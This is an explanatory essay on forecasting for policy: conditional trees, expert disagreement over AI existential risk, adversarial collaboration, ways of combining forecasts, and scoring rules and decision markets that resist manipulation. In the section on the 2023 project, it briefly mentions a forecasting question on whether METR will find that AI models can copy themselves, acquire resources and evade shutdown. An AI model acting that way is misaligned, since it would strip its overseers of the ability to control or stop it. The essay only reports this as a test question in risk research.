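The steps did help show where people disagreed. One participant in the North Korea workshop expected the four crises to develop differently until someone used a nuclear weapon, and identically afterwards. Another expected nearly the opposite. Two such experts could give the same chance of all-out war and still want very different policies, so asking each for only that figure would miss their disagreement.

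### Where reducing risk would pay most

The workshops also measured which steps matter most. The return on a step is the percentage by which the chance of all-out war falls if the probability of that step falls by 1%. Suppose 60% of the risk of all-out war comes from crises that cross every threshold, and the other 40% from crises that jump straight to a nuclear alert and then cross the remaining thresholds. Cutting the probability of that jump by 1% lowers the second part of the risk by 1% and leaves the first unchanged, so the total falls by 0.4% and the return is 0.4. Cutting the probability of any step after the alert by 1% lowers both parts by 1%, so the return is 1. In general, the return is the share of the total risk that passes through the step.

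The rankings of the steps by median return were fairly consistent across the three workshops, and the last three steps, from nuclear alert to all-out war, had the highest returns on average. Part of this agreement comes from the way the measure works. If the experts in the earlier example, who say 10% and 1% at every step, expect no jumps, the return is exactly 1 for each of the five steps for both of them, even though they disagree about the risk by a factor of 100,000. This is because the measure cancels out the level of risk and keeps only the route. The late steps also have high returns because the measure counts only all-out war, which most participants expected to come through those steps. In addition, everyone had to estimate the single steps, while any jump a participant left blank was given a return of zero.

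A direct jump to all-out war requires fewer unlikely events in a row, though, so it could have accounted for most of the risk, and in a few participants' forecasts it did.

A step with a high return can still be hard to change. At the later two workshops, the organisers told participants which step had the highest return by their own estimates and asked for a practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled, especially with the late steps. The Carnegie Endowment suggests working on early nuclear alerts instead. The participants' estimates implied a 40–45% chance that an adversary, if it alerted its forces, would do so before the crisis had killed another 100 people. Governments have also alerted their forces in past crises, so analysts have some history to study.

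Even here, the return may overstate what a policy would achieve, because it is accurate only if making one step less likely leaves the later steps just as likely to follow it. A government that alerts its forces after agreeing not to may be closer to using them than one that alerts them in every crisis. Halving the number of alerts would then remove less than half of the risk that a government alerts its forces and goes on to use them.

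### Choosing which events to ask about

The Carnegie workshops gave participants their thresholds, but a ministry usually has to decide for itself which events to include. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method from the Forecasting Research Institute for choosing them. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, often 2030, and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions.

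To compare the questions, they calculated how much each answer would be expected to change a forecaster's mind. Let U be the final outcome and C the earlier event. The size of a change from probability *q* to probability *p* is

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

and the value of the question's information is

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

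Suppose an adviser gives plan A a 40% chance of success. She thinks there is a 50% chance that enough builders will sign up by June. If they do, she would raise her forecast to 60%, and if they don't, she would lower it to 20%. The value of asking about the builders is 0.086, or 13% of the maximum for any question, which is 0.673, the value of learning whether the plan succeeds. An event with a 2% chance of happening that would raise her forecast to 90% would change her mind much more if it happened, but because it is so unlikely, asking about it is worth under 2% of the maximum.

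Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best popular question scored 0.28% and was about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of keeping superintelligent AI under control.

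The comparison favored the new questions. Most of them had already done well in quick ratings, many by the same eight people, while the websites' questions were popular ones that nobody had designed to be informative about extinction. The raters also disagreed a lot, so one person's strong opinion could raise a question's average. The scores depend on how much people think they would change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the first answers arrive in 2030.

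Conducting the interviews and writing 75 questions took a lot of work, and the researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A ministry could do this with a few advisers for each plan by asking what they would most like to know in six months.

The links in a conditional tree need not be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether they were. An event can therefore be useful for updating a forecast even if it is not worth bringing about. If builders sign up early, the adviser may take this as a sign that homeowners are keen and raise her forecast for plan A. Paying builders to sign up would give her no evidence about homeowners, and might add far less than 20 points to the chance of success.

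## Working through disagreement between experts

Suppose a ministry asks two groups of advisers how likely a plan is to succeed, and one group says 5% while the other says 50%. The ministry could average the two figures, decide which group to believe, or find out why they disagree.

The ministry should first check whether the dispute affects its choice. If success is worth 500 million, a plan that costs 10 million is worth adopting whichever group is right, and a plan that costs 300 million is not worth adopting in either case. But if the plan costs 100 million, it needs a chance of success above 20%, so the ministry has to know which group is closer to the truth. Picking a side makes sense if one group has a better record on similar questions. Without such a record, officials will be tempted to believe the group whose answer they prefer.

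Getting the advisers to share their evidence may help, but it may not resolve their disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't go on disagreeing if they started from the same probabilities and their current ones are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses this theorem and warns that real people may not share a starting point. If they don't, the same evidence can widen the gap. For example, if both groups agree that a piece of news doubles the odds of success, the 5% becomes 9.5% and the 50% becomes 67%, so the gap grows from 45 points to 57.

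### How adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together, on terms they settle beforehand. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman says his first was about forty years earlier, with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They ran many successful experiments on how people perceive motion but never agreed on the role of attention. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presented the method as new. An *Erratum* (2001) soon had to follow, because Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done much the same in 1988.

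Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about how to explain people's estimates about Linda, a fictional former philosophy student who is bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice. When one group estimates how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers, and another estimates how many are bank tellers and active feminists, the second estimate tends to be higher, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype. Hertwig suspected that some took "and" to mean bank tellers plus feminists, and he proposed a clearer wording.

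Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. In the first experiment, which used Hertwig's wording, the average estimate was 25 for bank tellers and 40 for feminist bank tellers, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed dropping an unrelated question about schoolteachers, and the effect disappeared (21 and 22). Kahneman proposed adding five unrelated questions, and the effect returned (14 and 23). Each man's proposed experiment gave the result he wanted, and they still disagreed at the end. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reports a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, in which the results for Linda favoured Kahneman but a second character produced no effect.

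Mellers and colleagues recommend that each side tell the arbiter in advance which results would change its mind, at least partly, and how it would interpret results it didn't expect. Otherwise people who dislike a result will claim afterwards that the test was bad. Both sides accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more study. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

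For the dispute about plan A, a ministry could adapt the method as follows:

1. Each group restates the other's case until the other accepts the summary.
2. The groups write questions that will have answers soon and that would move both of them. Suppose the 5% group doubts that builders will sign up. Both groups might then want to know how many have registered by June.
3. Everyone forecasts the answers, and gives plan A's chance of success under each possible answer.
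4. An arbiter records all of this, including what would change each person's mind.

People who have tried adversarial collaboration in science mostly speak well of it, but few come around to the other side's view. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that someone had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." The percentages may overstate the method's success, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project.

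Sides that disagree strongly may also agree only on tests that don't matter much. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a peripheral point. For example, the two groups of advisers could easily agree to forecast the date of the parliamentary vote, but they would learn nothing about builders from the result.

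### Two attempts to settle a dispute about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers blamed the format, suspecting that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments or that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

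Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, and published the results in March 2024. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The team recruited 11 sceptics who had given under 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants whom they expected to give over 10%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

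Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls. In each call, one person from each camp summarised the other's views, and the two looked for questions that might resolve their disagreement. The sceptics also read background material and questioned AI risk specialists.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
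| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median probability of catastrophe, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability of catastrophe, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median probability of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Median probability of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The camps moved slightly closer, but little of the movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Their median forecast rose, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

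Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each camp could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thinks the result counts against the concerned camp, because an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably weak. That is a reasonable point, but the organisers had picked these superforecasters for already thinking the risk was low.

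The bottom half of the table better explains the dispute. Both camps expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of severe harm over a thousand years, defined as extinction or a large fall in population or wellbeing. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would take over from humans and whether it would then kill everyone. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

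### Questions that would change minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible questions. The organisers turned the best into 33 forecasts that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. Nearly all the answers were due by 2030. The organisers ranked the questions by information value, the measure that McCaslin and colleagues used to build their conditional trees.

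Each camp's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030, and for the concerned it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. These questions scored 1.15% and 2.43% of the maximum. The median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate if the researchers halved theirs. Such answers show whom people trust, but a ministry can't commission a test of whether its advisers' peers will change their minds.

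The camps shared no other top questions. The concerned group wanted to know about war between major powers and progress in controlling AI, while the sceptics wanted to know about new technologies that could kill everyone and AI swinging an election. Some popular topics were of no value to the median member of either camp, including whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

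Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much closer the answer to each question would bring the two camps. They paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. For 49 of these pairs, the best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table shows one typical pair, using the study's pseudonyms.

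| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two probabilities in the table's last row into a single probability of 22%, which they used to calculate an expected gap of 21.5 points (the table's rounded figures give 21.7). The best question they found would therefore close only about a twentieth of the disagreement on average.

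Even that reduction in the expected gap depends on using the compromise figure of 22% for the chance that METR will find these abilities, which treats Yael's 31.5% as somewhat too high. By her own figures, her forecast has a 31.5% chance of rising to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance of falling to 19.4%, which averages out at the 22.9% she started with. She can't expect to move towards Blake, because if she did, she should have moved already. The sceptics are constrained too, since someone whose forecast is 0.1% would contradict themselves by giving it more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

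The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% if countries enforced a pause in AI research of at least six months by 2030, and at about 22% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants gave observational conditionals, asking what else would be true of a world that managed to agree on a pause, so it would be a mistake to read these forecasts as estimates of what a policy would do.

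When experts barely change their forecasts, an adversarial collaboration produces a description of their disagreement and a list of tests, but not a better probability. A government that couldn't choose between 0.10% and 25% before the project would find it about as hard to choose between 0.12% and 20% afterward. A shorter exercise may be enough to describe the disagreement. METR (2025) describes a pilot survey in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of faster AI progress, assuming various hypothetical test results.

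### What the first answers have settled

Most of the 2023 project's questions won't have answers until 2030, but some from the 2022 tournament already do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from September 2025, covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, though taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy, as averaging usually does. Accuracy was also unrelated to people's beliefs about long-run risks.

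The groups did differ on AI. Four of the questions concerned progress on tests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the four actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they weren't independent, because all four resulted from faster AI progress than expected, so the ratio of the averages, about 2.5 to 1, is probably a fairer measure.

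This is some reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress. But they had also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and were less accurate there. For example, the median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts may just expect more change in every field they study. A maths medal is also weak evidence on the main dispute in the 2023 project, which was about what powerful AI would do.

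New events have since narrowed a related disagreement without any organised debate. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the same panel of experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did. For example, the median superforecaster thought AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert thought it would do so by 2030.

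Both groups had watched the same nine months of AI progress, and the group that had expected less changed its views more. Evidence should have this effect when people disagree about something they can observe. But the scale measures AI's importance, not its danger, so two people could agree on an 8 and still disagree as much as Blake and Yael about whether anyone survives.

### Combining estimates that stay apart

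If the advisers on plan A still disagree when the ministry has to decide, the ministry may want a single figure. It could take the mean, the median or the average of the log odds. To average the log odds, it converts each probability *p* into ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averages the results, and converts that average back into a probability. The 5% becomes −2.94 and the 50% becomes 0. Their average is −1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 18.7%.

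| Advisers | Mean | Median | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 5%, one at 50% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| Four at 5%, three at 50% | 24.3% | 5% | 15.7% |
| Three at 5%, four at 50% | 30.7% | 50% | 22.1% |

If one adviser gives a plan a 5% chance of success and another gives it 50%, the mean is 27.5%, but averaging the log odds gives about 19%. A plan that needs a 20% chance would therefore pass under the first method and fail under the second. The median is a poor choice when opinion splits into two camps like this, because one person changing sides can move it from 5% to 50%. It works better when most estimates cluster together and a few are far from the rest.

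The mean is correct if the ministry thinks that one camp is right and that each is equally likely to be. Averaging log odds makes more sense when the advisers have seen different evidence and the ministry has no reason to trust one camp more than the other. It also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone agrees that some news doubles the odds of success, averaging log odds gives 31% whether the ministry combines the forecasts before or after the news. The mean gives 43% if the ministry combines them before the news and 38% if it does so after.

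But averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. One sceptic in the 2023 project initially gave a probability of 0.0000001%. Averaging the log odds of that forecast and the concerned group's initial median of 25% gives 0.0018%, whereas the mean of the two probabilities is 12.5%. Few people can have good grounds for being that sure about the rest of the century, so a ministry using log odds should set a minimum probability before it sees the forecasts.

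The method used to combine the forecasts can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose the first group gives plan B a 10% chance and the second gives it 40%. The mean puts plan A ahead, by 27.5% to 25%, while the average of log odds puts plan B ahead, by 21.4% to 18.7%. This can happen only because the groups rank the plans differently. If every adviser thinks A is more likely to succeed than B, all three methods put A first.

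The weight given to each group matters as much as the formula used to combine their forecasts. At the end of the 2023 project, the mean forecast was 0.46% among the sceptics and 23.8% among the concerned, which gives a mean of about 12% for all 22 participants. With 16 sceptics and 6 concerned participants, the overall mean would have been about 7%. The organisers chose equal numbers to make the debate fair, so the 12% partly depends on how they recruited.

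A single figure can also hide how little anyone knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* with a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is then between one in six and four in six. CSET argues that decision-makers should hear both numbers when ignorance matters more than randomness. The advisers' 5% and 50% aren't strict limits like these, but reporting both would still be more informative than reporting their average, 27.5%, which neither group believes.

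The ministry should also tell the minister why the two groups disagree. If one group doubts that builders will sign up, the minister might learn more from a trial in one town than from another round of forecasts, but won't know to ask for a trial after seeing only the average.

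## Scoring forecasts when only the chosen policy is observed

The Brier score reliably rewards honesty only if the forecasts don't affect which outcome is observed. They do when a ministry uses them to choose between plans. Suppose an adviser believes plan A has a 10% chance of success and plan B a 50% chance. The ministry will adopt whichever plan she rates higher and score only her forecast for that plan.

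| What she reports | Plan adopted | Her expected Brier score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for A, 50% for B (honest) | B | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% for A, 5% for B | A | 0.09 | 10% |

The forecaster gets a much better score by understating the chance that plan B, the better plan, will succeed. This lowers the ministry's chance of success by 40 percentage points. Nobody can catch her, because plan B is never tried. Her record will even look good, since her forecasts for the plans that go ahead will be perfectly calibrated.

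The lie improves her expected score because the part of the Brier score that comes from randomness, *q*(1 − *q*), is largest when the true chance *q* is 50% and shrinks as *q* approaches 0% or 100%. She therefore gains by steering the ministry towards the more predictable plan. If that is also the better plan, as with chances of 90% and 50%, she has no reason to lie. With two plans, lying improves her expected score whenever their chances add up to less than 100%. This is a greater concern for a ministry choosing between two plans that will probably fail than for one choosing between two that will probably work.

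An adviser may care as much about a published score as about money, so the problem can arise without payments. It can also arise without deliberate manipulation, because a ministry that keeps only the advisers with the best scores will tend to keep people who happen to favour predictable plans.

Asking more people only partly solves the problem, because collective lying can persist just as honesty can. Suppose ten advisers share these beliefs and the ministry averages their forecasts. If nine are honest, the tenth can only pull plan B's average down to 45.5%, so plan B still goes ahead and her 5% forecast earns a terrible score. But if all ten report 5% for plan B and one switches to her honest forecast, the average rises only to 9.5%, still below plan A's 10%.

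### Why changing the score is not enough

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule can give an adviser a positive reason to be honest about every option. A flat fee would remove the reason to lie, but also any reason to be accurate.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) extends the result to any procedure that sometimes leaves an option with no chance of adoption. To illustrate their argument, suppose two advisers agree about plan B but disagree about plan A, and a ministry is certain to adopt plan B. Since plan A will have no result, any given report earns both advisers the same expected score. Whatever report is best for one is best for the other, so the score can't lead both to report what they believe.

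Markets have a similar problem, but traders want to steer the decision for a different reason. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company must choose between solar and wind power. Market prices imply a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. If she corrects only the solar price, the company will choose wind and cancel the solar market, so she will earn nothing. If she also pushes the wind price down to zero, the company will choose solar and she will earn a reward for the correction. Under the example's scoring rule, she expects to gain 2/9 of a point by getting the company to invest in the option she believes is overrated.

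This is a separate fault from the selection problem in conditional markets, which can distort prices even if every trader is honest.

### Choosing at random and weighting the scores

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose has two parts. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of adoption, and divides the adviser's score by the chance of the option that goes ahead. Let the ministry adopt plan A with probability *d*ᴀ and plan B with probability *d*ʙ. Let *S*ᴀ and *S*ʙ be the adviser's expected Brier scores for each plan if the ministry adopts it. Her expected total is

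*d*ᴀ × (*S*ᴀ/*d*ᴀ) + *d*ʙ × (*S*ʙ/*d*ʙ)

= *S*ᴀ + *S*ʙ.

The adoption chances cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by lying to influence the choice, though she still can. Each remaining term is lowest when she is honest.

Suppose the ministry adopts the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. If the adviser is honest, her expected weighted score is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. If she reports 5% for plan B, it worsens to 0.54. Without the weighting, her expected score would be 0.24 if she were honest and 0.11 if she lied, so random choice alone would not stop her from lying.

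Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who only has time to mark one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless those questions carry correspondingly more weight.

The weighting makes the adviser's results much more variable. When plan A goes ahead on its 5% chance, the ministry multiplies her score by 20. If she pays €100 for each 0.01 of her weighted Brier score and forecasts honestly, she will usually lose about €2,600. But one time in 200, the ministry will draw plan A, the plan will succeed, and she will lose €162,000. Few people would accept those terms. The theory assumes that she cares only about her average result, but an adviser who did accept them might shade her forecasts to avoid the worst case.

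The ministry also bears a cost, because it must sometimes adopt the worse plan. In this example, its chance of success falls from 50% to 48%. If success is worth 500 million, the expected loss is 10 million, far less than the 200 million it would lose if the adviser steered it to plan A. Reducing the chance of the worse plan to 1% would cut the expected loss to 2 million, but the score would then be multiplied by 100. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that this trade-off is unavoidable. As an option's chance of adoption approaches zero, the market organiser's maximum possible payout grows without limit.

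Credibility may be the bigger obstacle. A minister who has been told that plan B is five times as likely to succeed must still adopt plan A if the random draw selects it. If advisers expect the minister to ignore the draw, they have the same reason to lie as if there were no draw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment may not be credible, and for a large national policy it probably isn't. It is more believable for small, repeated choices, such as which reminder letter to send to each town. For those choices, randomizing also removes the difference between observational and interventional probabilities.

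A market can offer the same incentives without exposing traders to huge losses. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, propose contracts whose payout is €1 divided by the option's chance of adoption. If plan A has a 5% chance of adoption, its contract would pay €20 if the ministry adopts the plan and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. If the plan would have a 10% chance of success once adopted, the contract is worth 10 cents, because the buyer has one chance in 200 of winning €20. Buyers can't lose more than they paid, and on average they earn the same as they would under the weighted scoring rule. But they don't get a refund if the ministry adopts the other plan, so buyers of a contract on an unlikely option usually lose everything they paid for it.

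Simulations suggest that markets without random choice may do less harm than they could in theory. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) trained simple computer programs to forecast whether each of two urns was of the desired type. Urns of that type held two-thirds red balls, and the others held one-third. Each program had private evidence about the urns and updated the previous program's forecasts, and the market used the final forecasts to choose an urn. With random choice and weighted scores, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When the market always took the urn with the higher forecast, they learned to manipulate it, but its decisions were often still good. These results may not apply to human traders.

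### Paying for success

A ministry that doesn't want to choose at random can pay the adviser when its plan succeeds. For a company, Chen and colleagues suggest offering one expert a percentage of the profit and asking which option to take. The expert then wants the company to choose well, and the company can always follow her advice. But her recommendation comes without a probability.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows how to get a probability too, by selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose the ministry offers its adviser tickets that each pay €100 if the adopted plan succeeds. The first costs €1, the second €2, and so on. She will keep buying until the price reaches what a ticket is worth to her.

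| | If she recommends A (10%) | If she recommends B (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets she buys | 10 | 50 |
| Total price | €55 | €1,275 |
| Expected payout | €100 | €2,500 |
| Expected profit | €45 | €1,225 |

She therefore recommends plan B, and the number of tickets she buys shows that she gives it a 50% chance.

The ministry doesn't learn how much better the adviser thinks plan B is than plan A, because an adviser who gives plan A a 49% chance of success will buy the same tickets as one who gives it 10%. It learns only which plan the adviser ranks first and how likely the adviser thinks that plan is to succeed. If the plans have different costs, the tickets have to pay according to success minus cost, and the ministry has to trust the adviser to compare the plans.

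Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this limit applies to every scheme that always gives the expert a reason to recommend the best option. Such a scheme can motivate her to report the expected value of the recommended option, but no other details about what might happen. If a ministry also rewarded the expert for accurately estimating the chance that a plan would finish a year late, she would have a reason to recommend a hopeless plan that was certain to be that late.

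Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show that there is an exception if the ministry knows the options aren't too similar. It can then add a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose success is worth one point to the adviser, and the ministry is sure that the plans' chances of success differ by more than 5 percentage points. An accuracy bonus of at most 0.05 points can then never make it worthwhile for the adviser to recommend the worse plan. But the ministry has to know something about the difference before it asks.

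The method is also harder to use with several advisers. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that experts must not be able to bet against the project, because anyone who had done so would profit from a bad decision. This removes the usual way to correct a price that is too high. A newcomer who thinks the favoured plan is overrated cannot bet against it, although someone who already holds tickets still gains if the ministry switches to a better plan.

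### Advisers with a stake in the choice

So far the adviser has cared only about her score or her tickets. Many experts also have a stake in which plan goes ahead. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case the mayor will rent a private banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

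Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for whatever she loses by being honest. If the kickback is €200, the mayor pays her an extra €200 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park, on top of an ordinary payment for accuracy. She then gets the €200 either way and has no reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. This example is easier than a choice between policies, because the mayor will find out whether it rained no matter where the ceremony is held.

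The mayor has to know how large the kickback is. Boutilier shows that if she knows it only roughly, she can still limit how much the forecaster will misreport and how much harm a bad decision will do. The limits are tighter when the payment penalizes errors most heavily near the probability at which she would change venue, because those errors can change her decision.

Compensating advisers to offset their stake in a decision soon becomes impractical for a ministry. If an adviser's firm would earn 1 million from plan B, the ministry would have to promise her the same amount if it chose plan A. It would do better to find an adviser without a stake, or to ask this one for a briefing and let others make the forecasts. Compensation is more practical for small, known interests, such as a manager's bonus. Nobody could calculate the right amount for an adviser who has defended plan B in public for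 ten years.

### Using repeated outcomes or a proxy

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that influence their own outcomes. For example, if a warning of rising COVID-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, cases may fall and make the warning wrong. Forecasting cases separately with and without distancing solves this problem, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision. But even when correct forecasts exist, the scoring may not reward them.

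The adviser in the opening example gave an honest forecast for the plan that was adopted, but Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring can reward a false forecast for that plan too. Suppose plan A is cheaper, and the ministry will adopt it if its forecast is at least 20%. The adviser still believes that plan A has a 10% chance and plan B a 50% chance. If she reports these probabilities, the ministry adopts plan B and her expected score is 0.25. If she raises her forecast for plan A to 20%, the ministry adopts the worse plan with the wrong probability for it, and her expected score improves to 0.10.

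Under their impossibility theorem, no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones, prevents this for every way in which a forecast might influence a choice. For unweighted scores, this holds even if every option always has some chance of adoption. The theorem doesn't rule out the methods above, because they use extra information. Weighted scores require knowing each option's chance of adoption, and payment for success relies on the decision-maker taking the option with the highest forecast value.

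Boeken and colleagues propose another way out for plans that a ministry can try several times. The adviser in the opening example gained from plan A's predictability, so they estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract that from her score. If a plan succeeds in a share *s* of *n* independent trials and the forecast was *f*, the corrected score is

(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

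On average this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the plan's true chance. An honest forecast therefore has an expected score of zero whether the true chance is 10% or 50%, so she can't improve her expected score by steering the ministry towards plan A. She isn't penalised for steering either, because what she says about a plan the ministry rejects doesn't affect her score. The formula also needs at least two results from the same plan under similar conditions. A ministry could use it for a training course run in twenty towns, but not for joining a currency union.

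The organiser can also score forecasts against something it will observe whichever plan it adopts. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) consider a decision-maker with private evidence about the options. For example, a ministry might have run a small pilot of each plan and kept the results secret. It asks advisers to forecast those results, scores the forecasts against the pilots, and adopts the plan that looks best. Since the choice doesn't affect the scores, the ministry doesn't need to choose at random.

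A decision-maker without such evidence could give one adviser a share of the project's value in return for an honest report, and ask the others to forecast that report. Or it could get the evidence from two people and check their reports against each other, a form of peer-based scoring. All three versions assume that the advisers' evidence is independent of the proxy, conditional on the truth about the plan, and that nobody colludes.

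A noisy proxy makes the plans look more alike. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the private signal is positive two thirds of the time for a good option and one third of the time for a bad one. An adviser who gives a plan a chance *p* of being good should then forecast a positive signal with probability

*p* × 2/3 + (1 − *p*) × 1/3 = (1 + *p*)/3.

For plans A and B, with chances of 10% and 50%, this gives 37% and 50%, so a 40-point difference shrinks to 13 points. The ministry can reverse the calculation, but doing so triples any error in the forecasts. It also has to know how closely the pilot tracks the real outcome, which may be what the experts disagree about.

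### What real decision markets have shown

Most recent field trials come from cryptocurrency organisations whose token holders vote on how to spend shared funds. Optimism, which runs a network based on the Ethereum blockchain, tested futarchy in 2025. According to its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the markets and the existing Grants Council each chose five projects to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The aim was to increase the value of assets users had deposited across a group of related networks.

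The contest opened on 27 February and ran for three weeks. Forecasters used play money, so Optimism could promise that they would lose nothing. They estimated how much each project's deposits would grow between 20 March and 12 June if the project received a grant.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* reports that the projects the markets chose gained more deposits over about three months than the Council's did. But the advantage came from one exceptional project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked just below its cutoff. With five projects on each side, one lucky pick can determine the result, so this is only weak evidence that the markets ranked projects better.

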